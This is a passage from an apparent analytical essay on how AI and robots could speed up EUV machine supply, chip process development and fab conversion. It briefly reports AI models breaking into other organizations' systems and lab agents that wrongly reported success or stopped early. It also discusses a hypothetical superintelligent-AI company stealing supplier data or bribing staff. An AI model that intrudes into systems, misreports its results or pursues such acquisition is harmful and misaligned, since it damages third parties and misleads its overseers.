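5. **The fabs supply chips for more AI and robots.** Once the network makes all its own machines, it needs little from outside except raw materials, energy and land.

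Forethought estimates that AI direction alone could raise the output of physical work about tenfold. It multiplies a factor of two for better workers, three for better-run companies and two for office workers who switch to manual jobs. That estimate is much too optimistic for EUV machines. The factor of three comes from comparing top companies with average ones, and ASML and Zeiss are already near the top. New workers would also need time to learn precision work, even with a very good AI guiding them. A gain of 50 to 100% seems more realistic, and much of it would depend on suppliers keeping up.

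The supply of robots is unlikely to hold back these first steps. Forethought expects that making millions of robots would take years after someone develops a perfect design, but toolmakers don't need millions. ASML has a little over 44,000 employees, many of whom work in offices. Even if its suppliers need several times as many robots as ASML does, one or two hundred thousand would meet much of the need. They would have to be very good, though, because a single mistake could ruin a mirror that took months to make.

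Robots don't strictly need leading-edge chips either. Older nodes are good enough for motor controllers, sensors and power chips. Samsung makes the main chip in Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer for robots, on an 8-nanometre process without EUV. A more capable robot might need a newer chip on board, but making these chips would take little fab capacity. If a wafer yields 100 good chips the size of Orin's, a million robots need 10,000 wafers, which is 12 days of output from a fab that starts 25,000 a month. Data centres that do the robots' more demanding computing could need far more wafers.

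Davidson acknowledges in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025) that growth needs many different products, including EUV machines, and that no country makes them all. This makes the sequence harder, because a country with excellent AI and plenty of robots would still need Dutch lithography machines, German mirrors and lasers, and Japanese chemicals. It could learn to make all of these itself, but trading would be much faster in the early steps.

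### How delays add up from one supplier to the next

Suppose that a group of companies wants to make more EUV machines and has to expand three tiers of suppliers. The lowest tier makes polishing and measuring machines, the middle tier makes mirrors with them, and the top tier assembles the EUV machines. Robots do all the physical work with present-day technology. The durations are invented but plausible:

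| Tier | Time to build the plant | Time to make the first products |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing and measuring machines | 6 months | 4 months |
| Mirrors | 6 months | 5 months |
| EUV machines | 6 months | 3 months |

If each tier waits for the tier below to deliver before it builds a plant, the first polishing machines come out after 10 months, the first mirrors after 21 and the first EUV machines after 30. If all three tiers build their plants at the same time, each can start production as soon as its plant is ready and the parts or machines from below have arrived. A tier's first products then come out at

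t = max(b, t_below) + p

where b is the time to build its plant, t_below is the month in which the tier below delivers, and p is its own production time. This gives 10 months for the polishing machines, 15 for the mirrors and 18 for the EUV machines.

If companies coordinate to expand every tier at once, they save a year, because two of the three construction periods disappear from the critical path. Halving the construction times would save nine months when the tiers expand in sequence, but only three when they expand together. Halving the production times would save six months either way, so when the tiers expand together, speeding up production steps such as polishing would save more time than speeding up construction.

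The group could avoid some waste by starting the top tier's plant in month 9, since it has nothing to assemble until month 15. A supplier that expands this early still risks being left with an empty plant if another supplier is late or demand falls. ASML is already taking some of this risk. Dassen said the company was preparing for 110 machines in 2028 before it had orders for all of them. Chipmakers are signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which makes them more willing to commit to ASML. In a rapid takeoff, AI companies could go further and pay every tier in advance.

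The 18 months cover only the first machines from the new plants. Installing them in a fab might take another month or two, and ramping up a copied process would take six to ten months under full automation. A fab equipped by the new supply chain would therefore reach full output after about 25 to 30 months. Existing suppliers could deliver some extra machines much earlier.

A large expansion also puts the most strain on the lowest tier of suppliers. Suppose Zeiss normally buys polishing machines equal to 10% of its stock each year. To make ten times as many mirrors with the same methods, it would have to add nine times its current stock. The machine makers would need 90 times their normal output to deliver those machines in one year, or 30 times to deliver them over three years. Other makers of precision machines could help, and Zeiss could run its current machines for more hours. Still,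 the first tenfold increase will probably be much slower than a doubling time for the whole economy suggests.

The estimates below are rough judgements. They assume that every important supplier gets the same AI and robots at the start and that demand is nearly unlimited.

| | Today | Cognitive automation | Full automation | Full automation with new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to delivery of one EUV machine, without a queue | 12–18 months | 9–13 months | 7–10 months | 3–5 months |
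| Time until yearly EUV output is ten times that of 2026 | About 9 years at 30% growth a year | 5–7 years | 3–4 years | 1.5–3 years |

Under cognitive automation, people still have to polish, assemble and calibrate, and suppliers have to train many more of them. Robots remove that limit, but building new plants and measuring repeatedly still take time. The last column assumes that AI finds a much quicker way to make mirrors, or a design that needs fewer of them. AI might also find a way to make leading-edge chips without EUV, which would make this bottleneck irrelevant.

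### Could AI build its own EUV machines in six months?

In 2025, a commenter on Davidson's LessWrong essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* made a much bolder claim. The commenter was evidently Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, because he calls that scenario his own best guess and links to an older Kokotajlo essay as his own. He and Davidson discussed an imaginary company, OpenBrain, the only one with superintelligent AI. Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse to help OpenBrain and wait six months for a competitor to catch up. Kokotajlo replied that OpenBrain could offer ASML's suppliers huge sums to supply it instead, and bet that it could then build its own machines in less than six months. It might also steal ASML's data, buy the company or bribe its employees.

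Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because companies like ASML keep secrets on computers without an internet connection and in people's heads. He also pointed out that ASML had filled its factories with many years of its suppliers' output. Even a far more efficient newcomer would need months to replace that, so he thought OpenBrain would do better to work with ASML.

Whether six months is plausible depends on where the parts come from. If Zeiss and Trumpf sold OpenBrain the mirrors and lasers they had made for ASML, OpenBrain would mainly have to assemble and calibrate the machines. People need four to five months for assembly, so a superintelligent AI with good robots might manage the whole job in six. It would still have to replace the parts and software that ASML makes itself, including much of the light source. But ASML would lose every set of mirrors that went to OpenBrain, so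 OpenBrain would gain EUV machines without adding to the world's total.

To increase the total, OpenBrain would need more mirrors, and so more machines to polish and measure them. In the example above, that took 18 months with robots and present-day technology, even though every supplier cooperated and already knew how to make its product.

The history of EUV suggests that starting without that knowledge would take much longer. Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, made the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006, and its first machine for high-volume production in 2018. For years the light sources produced only a few watts, when fabs needed about 250. The work would not have to take as long for superhuman AI, which would know that EUV works and roughly how. During the original development, nobody knew whether EUV would ever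 be practical, and funding was sometimes slow.

High-NA EUV is a better comparison. ASML already had working EUV machines, experienced suppliers and plenty of money when it began, but it still needed almost ten years to deliver the first High-NA machine that met its full specification. To fit that into six months, AI and robots would have to do everything 20 times faster, including making the mirrors. If just one of the ten years was spent on steps that AI could only make twice as fast, those steps alone would take the full six months.

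China's attempt to build its own EUV machine shows how far know-how can get a country without access to the usual suppliers. Export controls keep China from buying the machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team had taken parts from older ASML machines but struggled to get mirrors as good as those from Zeiss.

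If those dates hold, China will need three to five years to get from a prototype to working chips. ASML needed 12 years to get from its first research machines to a machine for high-volume production, which is a more demanding goal. Copying therefore seems to save a lot of time, but six months would still mean working six to ten times as fast as China hopes to work from a finished prototype. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kokotajlo, because OpenBrain could buy from Zeiss and China can't. But it suggests that good mirrors are hard to replace, even for a rich country with many skilled engineers and people who have worked on the real machine.

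Kokotajlo also considers a route that avoids ASML, in which superintelligent AI designs and builds nanobots. He puts the chance that it could do this within three months at between 5% and 50%. The AI would work out the theory, then run carefully chosen experiments in perhaps thousands of laboratories at once. He argues mainly that earlier inventions, such as nuclear weapons, would have sounded just as unlikely beforehand. That is a good reason not to dismiss the idea, but it isn't evidence that three months would be enough, and nuclear weapons took years to build even after physicists knew the principle.

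With technology close to today's, OpenBrain would get more chips sooner by cooperating with existing companies than by building its own machines. Its AI could help ASML assemble machines faster, speed up the machines already in fabs, and help Zeiss polish mirrors in fewer rounds. This could all start before anyone had built a new plant. ASML would be well placed to ask for a large share of the profits, at least until a competitor also had superintelligent AI to offer.

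## How far AI could speed up the development of new processes and materials

More EUV machines help a fab only if it has a manufacturing process to run on them. Most new fabs copy a process that already works, so they don't have to wait for research. But the first fab on a new node has to wait, as would any fab that used the new tools and materials in the most optimistic of the three automation cases.

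### How engineers develop a node

Development starts with pathfinding, in which engineers compare transistor and wiring designs and choose which ones the node will use. They rely on simulations and small test structures, and they usually pick ideas that are already years old. Researchers at Berkeley made transistors with a vertical silicon fin in the late 1990s, but Intel didn't produce them in volume until 2011.

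Engineers then need a recipe for every step, such as the gas flows, pressure, power and temperature for etching. During integration, they run the steps in order and fix problems that arise when one step changes the conditions for another. Finally, they qualify the process by showing that it gives steady results and that the chips last. A common industry standard requires 77 chips from each of three lots to run at high temperature for 1,000 hours without a failure. If all 231 pass, engineers can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such chips would fail the test.

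| Stage | Result | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinding | A choice of transistor, wiring and materials | 1.5–2 years |
| Recipes and integration | A complete process that makes working test chips | 2–3 years |
| Qualification | Evidence that the process is steady and the chips last | 9–12 months |

Chipmakers don't publish a standard breakdown, so the times for each stage are rough estimates. The total of four to six years fits N2, which TSMC began to develop in 2019 and put into volume production in late 2025. Variants of an existing node take less time to develop. TSMC introduced N3X, a version of N3 for high-performance computing, in 2023, qualified it in 2024 and started volume production in 2025.

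A company can build a fab while its engineers are still developing the process. If the process takes four more years, finishing the building before then won't produce the first chips any sooner.

A new node offers only a modest advantage over copying an old one. TSMC expects A14 chips to use 25 to 30% less power than N2 chips at the same speed, and to fit about 20% more logic into the same area. For AI, these gains are worth roughly as much as 20 to 40% more N2 capacity. If robots could double the number of N2 fabs in the time it takes to develop A14, copying N2 would add much more computing power than switching to A14.

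Over a longer period, research matters more. Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research effort has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though this includes gains from chip design as well as manufacturing. It thinks chip technology could still improve about a hundredfold within the present approach.

### Tuning a single step

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on AI and process recipes, a game set up at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools. Testing a recipe on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, so engineers usually try only about a hundred of the trillions of possible combinations. In the game, players used a simulator instead of wafers. They had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide,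 and paid an imaginary $1,000 for each recipe plus $1,000 for each batch of recipes. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

Six engineers with doctorates took part. The best, who had more than seven years of experience, reached the target for $105,000. The researchers then tried three versions of Bayesian optimization, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. They ran each version 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat that engineer. One run that they allowed to continue needed $739,000 to reach the target.

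The best approach was for the expert to do the rough tuning, narrow the range of settings, and then hand over to an algorithm. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little guidance, while a later one meant paying for human guesses that were no longer very good.

But halving the cost probably didn't halve the time. The engineers tested four recipes per batch on average, so $105,000 would pay for about 21 batches. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch, so if the expert spent the first $20,000 on four batches, the other $32,000 would pay for 16 more, or 20 in total. To save time, an AI would have to choose several good recipes for each batch.

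The result is also dated, because the algorithms started without any knowledge of etching. The expert's advantage was knowing where to look, and a language model trained on the plasma etching literature should have some of that advantage.

Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), including a co-author from Lam, took a different approach in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*. They trained one neural network to simulate an etching machine and another to generate a recipe for a desired hole. The second network is trained on the simulation, then adjusts its recipes using results from the real machine. It found suitable etching recipes in five rounds and did much better than both human experts and Bayesian optimization. But the simulation needs data from the machine to begin with, so the method is more useful for adapting a known process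 than for starting a new one.

Language-model agents can start with no data. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in a simulation of atomic layer deposition. In this technique, a machine lets two gases in by turns, and each reacts with the surface until no free spots are left. If the pulses of gas are long enough, every cycle adds the same thickness. When the other gas has plenty of time, the growth per cycle is

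full growth × (1 − e^(−kt))

where t is the length of the pulse and k is the speed of the reaction. With k at 1 per second, a two-second pulse gives 86% of full growth and a five-second pulse gives 99%. The agents had to find pulses that were long enough without wasting time.

They reported success in all but one of 200 runs, but some of those reports were wrong. For a slow reaction, GPT-5 settled on recipes with 99% of full growth when its first guess was two seconds, but only 86% on average when it started from 0.2 seconds. One test with a very long pulse would have exposed the mistake. *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025) describes a similar problem with an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It stopped long before its experiment time ran out, so the researchers had a program tell it to continue until it had used 90% of that time.

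All three models date from 2025, and today's are much stronger. Stopping too early looks like a fault that better models and better instructions can fix. A more important limitation is that the reactors were simulated, so the models didn't have to deal with problems such as leaking gas lines or wait for physical tests.

### Correcting the masks

Computational lithography is easier to automate because engineers already do most of the work on computers. Light spreads as it passes the edges of a pattern, so the shapes on the wafer differ from those on the mask. Engineers distort the mask to compensate. Their recipe may have a few dozen lines of general settings and thousands or tens of thousands of lines of rules for particular patterns. A new rule that fixes one spot can spoil another.

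Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VPEvolve*, gave this job to an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. The agent reads the errors, changes a setting or writes a rule, runs a commercial simulator and records what it learned for the next attempt. The researchers tested it on 20 pieces of chip layout, with ten attempts at each. They measured the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position:

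| Average worst error | Transistor gates | First wiring layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimization | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| *VPEvolve* agent | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

Bayesian optimization did badly because it could only tune settings chosen in advance, while the agent could add rules. Simpler agents using the same model could also write rules, but with the same actions and number of attempts they got no lower than 16.5 nanometres on the gate layer. So how engineers connect a model to their tools and records seems to matter a great deal, at least for a model of this size.

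The layouts came from a free design kit for a 45-nanometre process, which is nearly two decades behind the leading edge, and the results are simulated. Even so, this is good evidence for cognitive automation. An agent can try thousands of corrections without using a wafer, and engineers need to expose wafers only to check the final masks and the simulator's accuracy.

### Predicting, making and qualifying a material

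AI has made the most progress in predicting new materials. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME software predicted about 380,000 stable crystals, meaning crystals whose atoms would stay in their arrangement. The predictions don't include instructions for making the crystals, let alone for growing them as even films a few nanometres thick inside narrow trenches.

In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists soon objected that the team had misidentified many of the products and hadn't shown that any were new. The robots could mix and heat powders around the clock, but interpreting the results was harder.

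Work on thin films is closer to what a fab needs. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes an automated system that grew films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. It used Bayesian optimization to choose the temperature, the power and the flows of two gases. The researchers then extracted simple rules, and a person who followed them without an optimizer nearly matched the system's best film after 58 runs. Rules found in an automated laboratory can therefore be useful to people elsewhere, though this study covered only one kind of film and four settings.

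Language models are only beginning to control such machines. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a model wrote the recipes for a real sputtering machine, and the researchers checked the mirrors by measuring how well they reflected X-rays. The researchers knew of no earlier case in which a language model had written recipes for a real deposition campaign and someone had used a structural measurement to compare the result with a human's. According to *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026), the start has been slow partly because experiments take time and money, and a bad instruction can damage valuable equipment.

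Qualifying a material for a production line is a different problem, because the material has to suit all the other steps. For instance, once the transistors and the first wires are in place, later steps generally have to stay below about 400 °C. Suppliers also have to deliver the material in bulk at consistent purity. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* explains that a resist's chemistry limits the settings a fab can use, while the need for stable mass production limits the chemistry, including the liquid's viscosity and how quickly its solvent evaporates. It recommends designing the chemistry and the process settings together.

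Hafnium oxide shows how long all this can take. By the late 1990s, researchers knew it was a promising replacement for the silicon dioxide that insulated transistor gates. But it worked poorly with the silicon gates of the time, so Intel had to replace the gates with metal as well. It began producing chips with both changes in 2007. A model that predicted the trouble with the gates could have saved years, whereas a better prediction of hafnium oxide's basic properties would have saved little of that time.

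### Could simulation replace most test wafers?

The argument that it could has four premises:

1. **Known physics governs every step.** This is true, but nobody can calculate a step exactly. Simulations of individual atoms usually advance by about a femtosecond at a time, so a one-minute etch would take 60 million billion steps.
2. **Approximate models can be accurate enough.** This is partly true today. *EPreNet*, a paper on predicting the shapes that etching leaves, cites an earlier network whose average error for one kind of distortion was below 15%, but notes that most models cover only a few key parameters. Superhuman AI could surely do better.
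3. **The models stay accurate when engineers join them together.** This is the weakest premise, since each model's output becomes the next one's input, errors included.
4. **The remaining physical tests take little time.** Removing 90% of the wafers saves little time if the other 10% have to run one after another.

Many engineers would reject the third premise. They argue that steps interact in ways that no model captures, as the hafnium oxide and the silicon gates did. Data that could reveal such interactions is also scarce. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* notes that there is little clean data for each new stack of films on a wafer, so a model tends to memorize its examples rather than learn a general rule. Kanarik and colleagues expect this problem to persist because complicated interactions matter most close to the target, where a model has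 to be most accurate.

A model could still save time without predicting the right recipe, if it narrowed the search enough that engineers had to test only a few wafers. In the etching game, restricting the settings to the expert's ranges raised a random recipe's chance of working from about one in 33,000 to one in 370. If a better model raised that chance to one in ten, engineers could test a different recipe on each wafer of a 25-wafer lot and have a 93% chance of finding at least one that worked in that first round.

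This reply is convincing for single steps, but less so for integration. Suppose a node has 20 new steps, which form 190 pairs. If 5% of the pairs clash in ways the models don't predict, engineers face about ten unexpected problems. Some will appear only after others are fixed, so the engineers can't solve them all in one pass through the line. If they solve three per pass, they need four passes. A fast lot takes 48 days to complete 80 layers, so four passes take about six months.

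AI could plausibly replace most test wafers without shortening development nearly as much, because development time depends more on the number of successive rounds of testing than on the number of wafers. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* collects many projects that use AI to speed up the simulation of devices and process steps, but simulating parts of the process well is much easier than predicting how a thousand steps will work together. No published experiment has shown AI making that prediction for a leading-edge node.

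### Why TSMC's Mii is sceptical

On 15 September 2026, students in Taipei asked Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, about AI at work. He said that TSMC doesn't currently find AI very useful for creating the next generation of chip technology, according to 凤凰网科技's *台积电COO：AI像三岁超人，在尖端芯片设计上不太实用* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. A lack of high-performance equipment is among the things holding back A14 and its successor A10, and he said AI can't help with that.

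Mii also compared AI to a three-year-old Superman, very powerful but unaware of the damage it can do. He worried that employees could leak or lose confidential data by using AI carelessly, and mentioned incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems.

His view is strong evidence about TSMC today but weaker evidence about what AI could do, because a company that is very careful about letting AI handle its research data will probably get less out of it. AI has already helped TSMC validate new tools faster, so Mii presumably meant the invention of new processes rather than all engineering work. IT之家's *台积电COO米玉杰：AI像三岁超人，在尖端芯片设计上不太实用* (2026) extends his doubts to the design of leading-edge chips. But in November TSMC previewed a kit of AI agents that, according to Shilov's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026), should speed up chip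 designers' work.

His point about equipment could mean two things. TSMC may have too few advanced tools for its experiments, in which case AI could help by getting the same knowledge from fewer tests. Or the tools may not be good enough, as 李's reference to the capability of high-end equipment in *研发作用有限？* suggests. Someone would then have to invent and build better ones. Superhuman AI might help with that too, but only as fast as toolmakers could build the machines it designed.

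### How short development could become

The estimates below cover the time from the start of pathfinding to a qualified process, excluding the production ramp. They are rough judgements for a new node that differs from the last one about as much as N2 differs from N3.

| Months | Today | Cognitive automation | Full automation | Full automation with new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinding | 18–24 | 8–14 | 5–8 | 3–5 |
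| Recipes and integration | 24–36 | 14–21 | 9–14 | 5–7 |
| Qualification | 9–12 | 7–10 | 5–7 | 3–4 |
| **Total** | **51–72** | **29–45** | **19–29** | **11–16** |

The estimates in the integration row are based on the assumption that the number of successive passes determines how long integration takes. Two to three years is enough time for 15 to 23 passes of 48 days each. Cognitive automation might reduce the number of passes needed to 9 to 13 through better simulations and faster diagnosis. Under full automation, robots could prepare samples and repair tools at any hour, and 6 to 9 passes might be enough. New tools that halve the length of each pass would also halve the total time.

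AI could shorten qualification less. A wafer lot needs about seven weeks in the line, one or two weeks for packaging and six weeks for the 1,000-hour test. Even a process that passes at the first attempt therefore takes about three and a half months to qualify, unless the owner starts production before the test ends.

A material that no fab has used could take longer than the times in the table, particularly if its suppliers need new plants. One that replaces a similar material in a single process step could take much less time.

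The most optimistic estimates for construction and the ramp, three to five months each, assume new tools and processes that have to be developed first. If that development takes 11 to 16 months after superhuman AI and capable robots arrive, the first fab to use the new tools and processes can't open within a few months of their arrival, however fast the robots build. Later fabs that copy it could open within a few months of the start of construction.

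## Converting existing fabs instead of building new ones

Companies can also install new tools in existing buildings. Epoch AI estimates that this takes about two years, compared with four to five for a new fab. Waiting for the tools takes 12 to 18 months of that time, which leaves 6 to 12 months to install them and raise the yield.

Those last 6 to 12 months are an optimistic estimate, since Wei's figures for the same work add up to two to three years. Epoch AI's figure is therefore more realistic for a fab that already makes similar chips, with trained staff and a working recipe, than for an old building a company has just bought.

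The estimate for new fabs relies mostly on American data, which include slow federal environmental reviews. With Exyte's durations, an American owner would finish a new cleanroom about 38 months after starting permits and design. If tools take 12 to 18 months to arrive, an owner who already has a suitable cleanroom could start installing them 20 to 26 months sooner. In Taiwan a new cleanroom takes only 18 to 20 months, so converting an existing one would save zero to eight months.

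### Four ways to avoid a new site

| Method | What the owner can skip | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Get more from installed tools | All construction and most new tools | Upgrades, tests of the changed settings |
| Fill an empty shell | Site, foundations, frame | Cleanroom if unfinished, tools, qualification, ramp |
| Convert a line to a newer node | The whole building and most tools | Some new tools, qualification, ramp |
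| Buy another company's fab | Site, foundations, frame, usually the cleanroom | Negotiation, clearing out old tools, changes to utilities, new tools, qualification, ramp |

The quickest method is to get more output from installed tools, and AI already helps with this. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC uses generative AI to find settings that make tools work faster without harming the wafers. Other software schedules wafer lots and the cleaning of each tool's chamber. TSMC hasn't published how much output this adds.

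Keeping tools busy 95% of the time instead of 85% would raise output by 12%, but under FabTime's formula for waiting times, each lot would take 6.7 times its processing time instead of 2.7. If AI also cut the variability of arrivals and processing times by two thirds, each lot would take only 2.9 times its processing time. Fewer breakdowns could add another 5% or so to output, which suggests a total gain of roughly 10 to 20%.

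Filling a shell can also be quick when the fab next door runs the same process. *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (Global Semi Research, 2026) summarizes an interview with an unnamed industry expert about a new N3 phase at Fab 18, TSMC's large site in Tainan. The expert expects tools to enter in the first quarter of 2027 and production to start late in the second quarter at the earliest, with full output of 25,000 wafers a month within another year. Production would then start three to six months after the tools move in, much sooner than the year that Wei allows. A shell also gives the owner time to change which chips the fab will make. TSMC planned its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, for 7-nanometre-class chips and now intends to make N3 chips there, although Tom's Hardware lists construction as stalled.

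### How TSMC turns older lines into N3 lines

TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a node that has reached its planned level, according to TrendForce (2026), but demand for AI chips led it to make an exception for N3. Focus Taiwan reported that in April 2026 Wei told investors TSMC was converting some capacity in Taiwan from N5, the previous major node. TSMC is also shifting capacity among N7, N5 and N3 to get as many wafers as possible, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

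Converting capacity between N5 and N3 is unusually easy. N3 reuses 85 to 90% of the tools for N5, and Fab 18 makes both. To convert an N5 fab with 2,000 tools to N3, TSMC would have to add or replace only 200 to 300. But some of these are probably EUV machines, because N3 prints more of its layers with EUV. If each wafer needs 50% more EUV exposures, the existing EUV machines can process only two thirds as many wafers until more arrive.

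An expert interviewed by Global Semi Research expects TSMC to add 25,000 N3 wafers a month within a year at Fab 15B in Taichung, which makes older chips. The fab already has the cleanroom and the workers. Even without a full conversion, N5 and N3 production can share some of the equipment for the wiring layers.

TSMC's total N3 capacity is growing quickly, but estimates differ. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) puts it at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce relays an estimate of 150,000 for the first half of the year and 180,000 for early in the fourth quarter. Neither source separates converted lines from new ones, so we can't tell from these estimates how much of the growth came from conversions.

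### Micron's purchase in Tongluo

Micron's new site in Taiwan is a good test of buying a fab against building one, because the company is building a cleanroom of the same size in Japan. On 17 January 2026, Micron signed a letter of intent to pay the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip $1.8 billion for its fab in Tongluo (Micron, 2026). The fab's cleanroom is 300,000 square feet (28,000 square metres), half the size of each of the four cleanrooms Micron plans in New York. Micron completed the purchase on 15 March and planned to start converting the cleanroom that month (Micron, 2026).

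The company first expected meaningful output in the second half of 2027. In June it brought its forecast for the first sizeable shipments forward to mid-2027, according to *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). That would be about 15 months after the purchase and 17 after the letter of intent.

Micron broke ground on the cleanroom in Hiroshima in July 2026 and plans to move tools in 24 to 29 months later, in the second half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026). If production starts a year after that, the new cleanroom will take about three years to reach the stage that Tongluo should reach in 15 months. Micron also broke ground on a fab in Singapore in early 2026 and expects its first wafers in the second half of 2028.

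Micron's purchase of the Tongluo fab provides little evidence about how quickly a company could convert an old fab to N3 or N2, which require EUV machines. The existing cleanroom can't take these machines, according to SemiAnalysis posts collected in PulseAugur's *Micron's Tongluo fab capacity may exceed estimates with EUV upgrades*. SemiAnalysis expects the cleanroom to handle at least 45,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and expects Micron to use it for an older generation of DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers, that doesn't need EUV. Micron would therefore avoid ASML's queue for EUV machines as well as most of the construction.

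Micron has started building a second cleanroom beside the first, and this one will support EUV. Using the old building for quick output and the new one for later nodes seems sensible.

Companies can also convert buildings that were never chip fabs. TSMC bought a factory in Tainan where Innolux had made liquid-crystal displays and turned it into a packaging plant. Packaging connects finished chips to each other and to their memory. The plant should handle more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Packaging tolerates more dust and vibration than making transistors does, so a display factory would be much harder to turn into a leading-edge fab.

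### What an old building can't easily take

A fab floor has to be strong and vibrate very little. Builders can strengthen it by adding columns or steel beams under heavy tools, but limiting vibration is harder. An office floor can move at 400 micrometres a second without bothering anyone, whereas common standards for the most sensitive tools allow only about 3 to 6. Builders can put a tool on its own stiff base or on supports that cancel vibrations, but these work less well if the whole building sways or the columns stand too far apart.

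EUV machines also need a lot of height. Technicians lift out heavy parts with an overhead crane, which needs room above the machine. The laser usually sits on the floor below and sends its beam up through an opening. In an old fab, pipes, air filters and wafer transport rails may block both the crane and the opening. Builders can move them, but if the roof is too low, a new building may be quicker.

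The power supply usually needs work too. An EUV machine uses more than a megawatt, roughly ten times as much as older lithography machines. Six machines, enough for 25,000 wafers a month in the earlier example, would add about 7 megawatts to a fab that might already use 100. The grid can often supply that, but the fab may need new transformers, as well as new cooling units because nearly all the power turns into heat. EUV machines also use hydrogen to keep tin off the mirrors, so crews have to add gas pipes, leak detectors and equipment to burn the waste gas.

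More complicated chips need more tool time, water and chemicals per wafer. Suppose a fab has enough of each to make 25,000 wafers a month with 1,000 steps per wafer. If the new process has 1,300 steps and each step needs as much as before, the same fab can make only about 19,000 wafers a month. To get back to 25,000, the owner has to find room for more tools and expand the water and waste treatment plants.

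Crews must also drill and cut near tools that can't tolerate dust or shaking. They can seal off part of the cleanroom, but the owner still loses some output. The number of months needed to recover it is

output lost during the work ÷ extra monthly output afterwards

Suppose TSMC converts a line that makes 25,000 N5 wafers a month into one that makes 20,000 N3 wafers, and each N3 wafer provides 50% more computing power. The line then provides as much computing power each month as 30,000 N5 wafers, a gain of 5,000. If the work halves output for six months, TSMC loses 75,000 N5 wafers and needs 15 months after the conversion to make up for them. These numbers are invented, and a careful conversion could lose much less, but the example suggests that converting N5 lines is a slow way to add computing power, even if customers will pay more for N3.

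An older line that can't make good AI chips is harder to convert, but it adds much more AI computing power because no AI chip production is lost during the conversion. The conversion does disrupt production of other chips. When Micron (2026) announced the deal, it explained that Powerchip has to move its own production out of Tongluo. Some memory makers have also moved cleanroom space from NAND, the memory used for storage, to DRAM. This limits the supply of NAND, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). Micron's average NAND price then rose by more than 80% in one quarter, although strong demand was also a cause.

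### How many wafers existing buildings could add

TSMC's N3 and N2 lines should together have capacity for about 270,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The estimates below show how much capacity TSMC could add at its existing sites. They assume that each new phase adds 25,000 wafers a month, that N5 lines lose 20% of their capacity when converted to N3, and that Fab 15B, which shares fewer tools with N3, loses 40%. The expert estimates that Fab 15B now produces 4,500 to 5,000 wafers a day.

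| Source of capacity | Extra wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 10–20% more from existing N3 and N2 lines | 27,000–54,000 |
| Five buildings that TSMC is equipping or still constructing | 125,000 |
| Four N5 phases at Fab 18 | 80,000 |
| Fab 15B | 80,000–90,000 |
| **Total** | **About 310,000–350,000** |

TSMC could therefore slightly more than double its N3 and N2 capacity without a new site. The gain in computing power would be smaller, because the N5 lines already make AI chips. The five buildings (three in Arizona, one in Kumamoto and one in Taichung) are also already in TSMC's plans, so faster work would bring their output forward but not increase it. Other companies have a few similar projects, such as Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, where construction has resumed, according to *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026).

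To convert space beyond these sites, owners would have to cut production of other chips. Fabs around the world can process very roughly ten million 30-centimetre wafers a month, mostly for memory and older logic chips. If owners converted a fifth of that capacity and got half as many leading-edge wafers from the same space, they would gain another million a month. Adding that to TSMC's 270,000 and the 310,000 to 350,000 above gives about 1.6 million, which is six times TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026, or between two and three doublings.

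The extra million wafers would need 240 EUV machines, which would take ASML more than three and a half years to make at its 2026 rate, so machines would run short before buildings did. If ASML made ten times as many machines a year, one year's production could equip fabs for 2.7 million wafers a month, and suitable old buildings would soon be full. Many of these old fabs also make the memory, power chips and motor controllers that AI servers and robots need, so the practical limit is probably well below six times.

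### Which kind of automation gains most

An existing cleanroom saves time only if a new one would be ready later than the tools. The earlier estimates for each case, which assume that permits are ready and ASML has no queue, allow a comparison:

| Months | Taiwan today | Cognitive automation | Full automation | Full automation with new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
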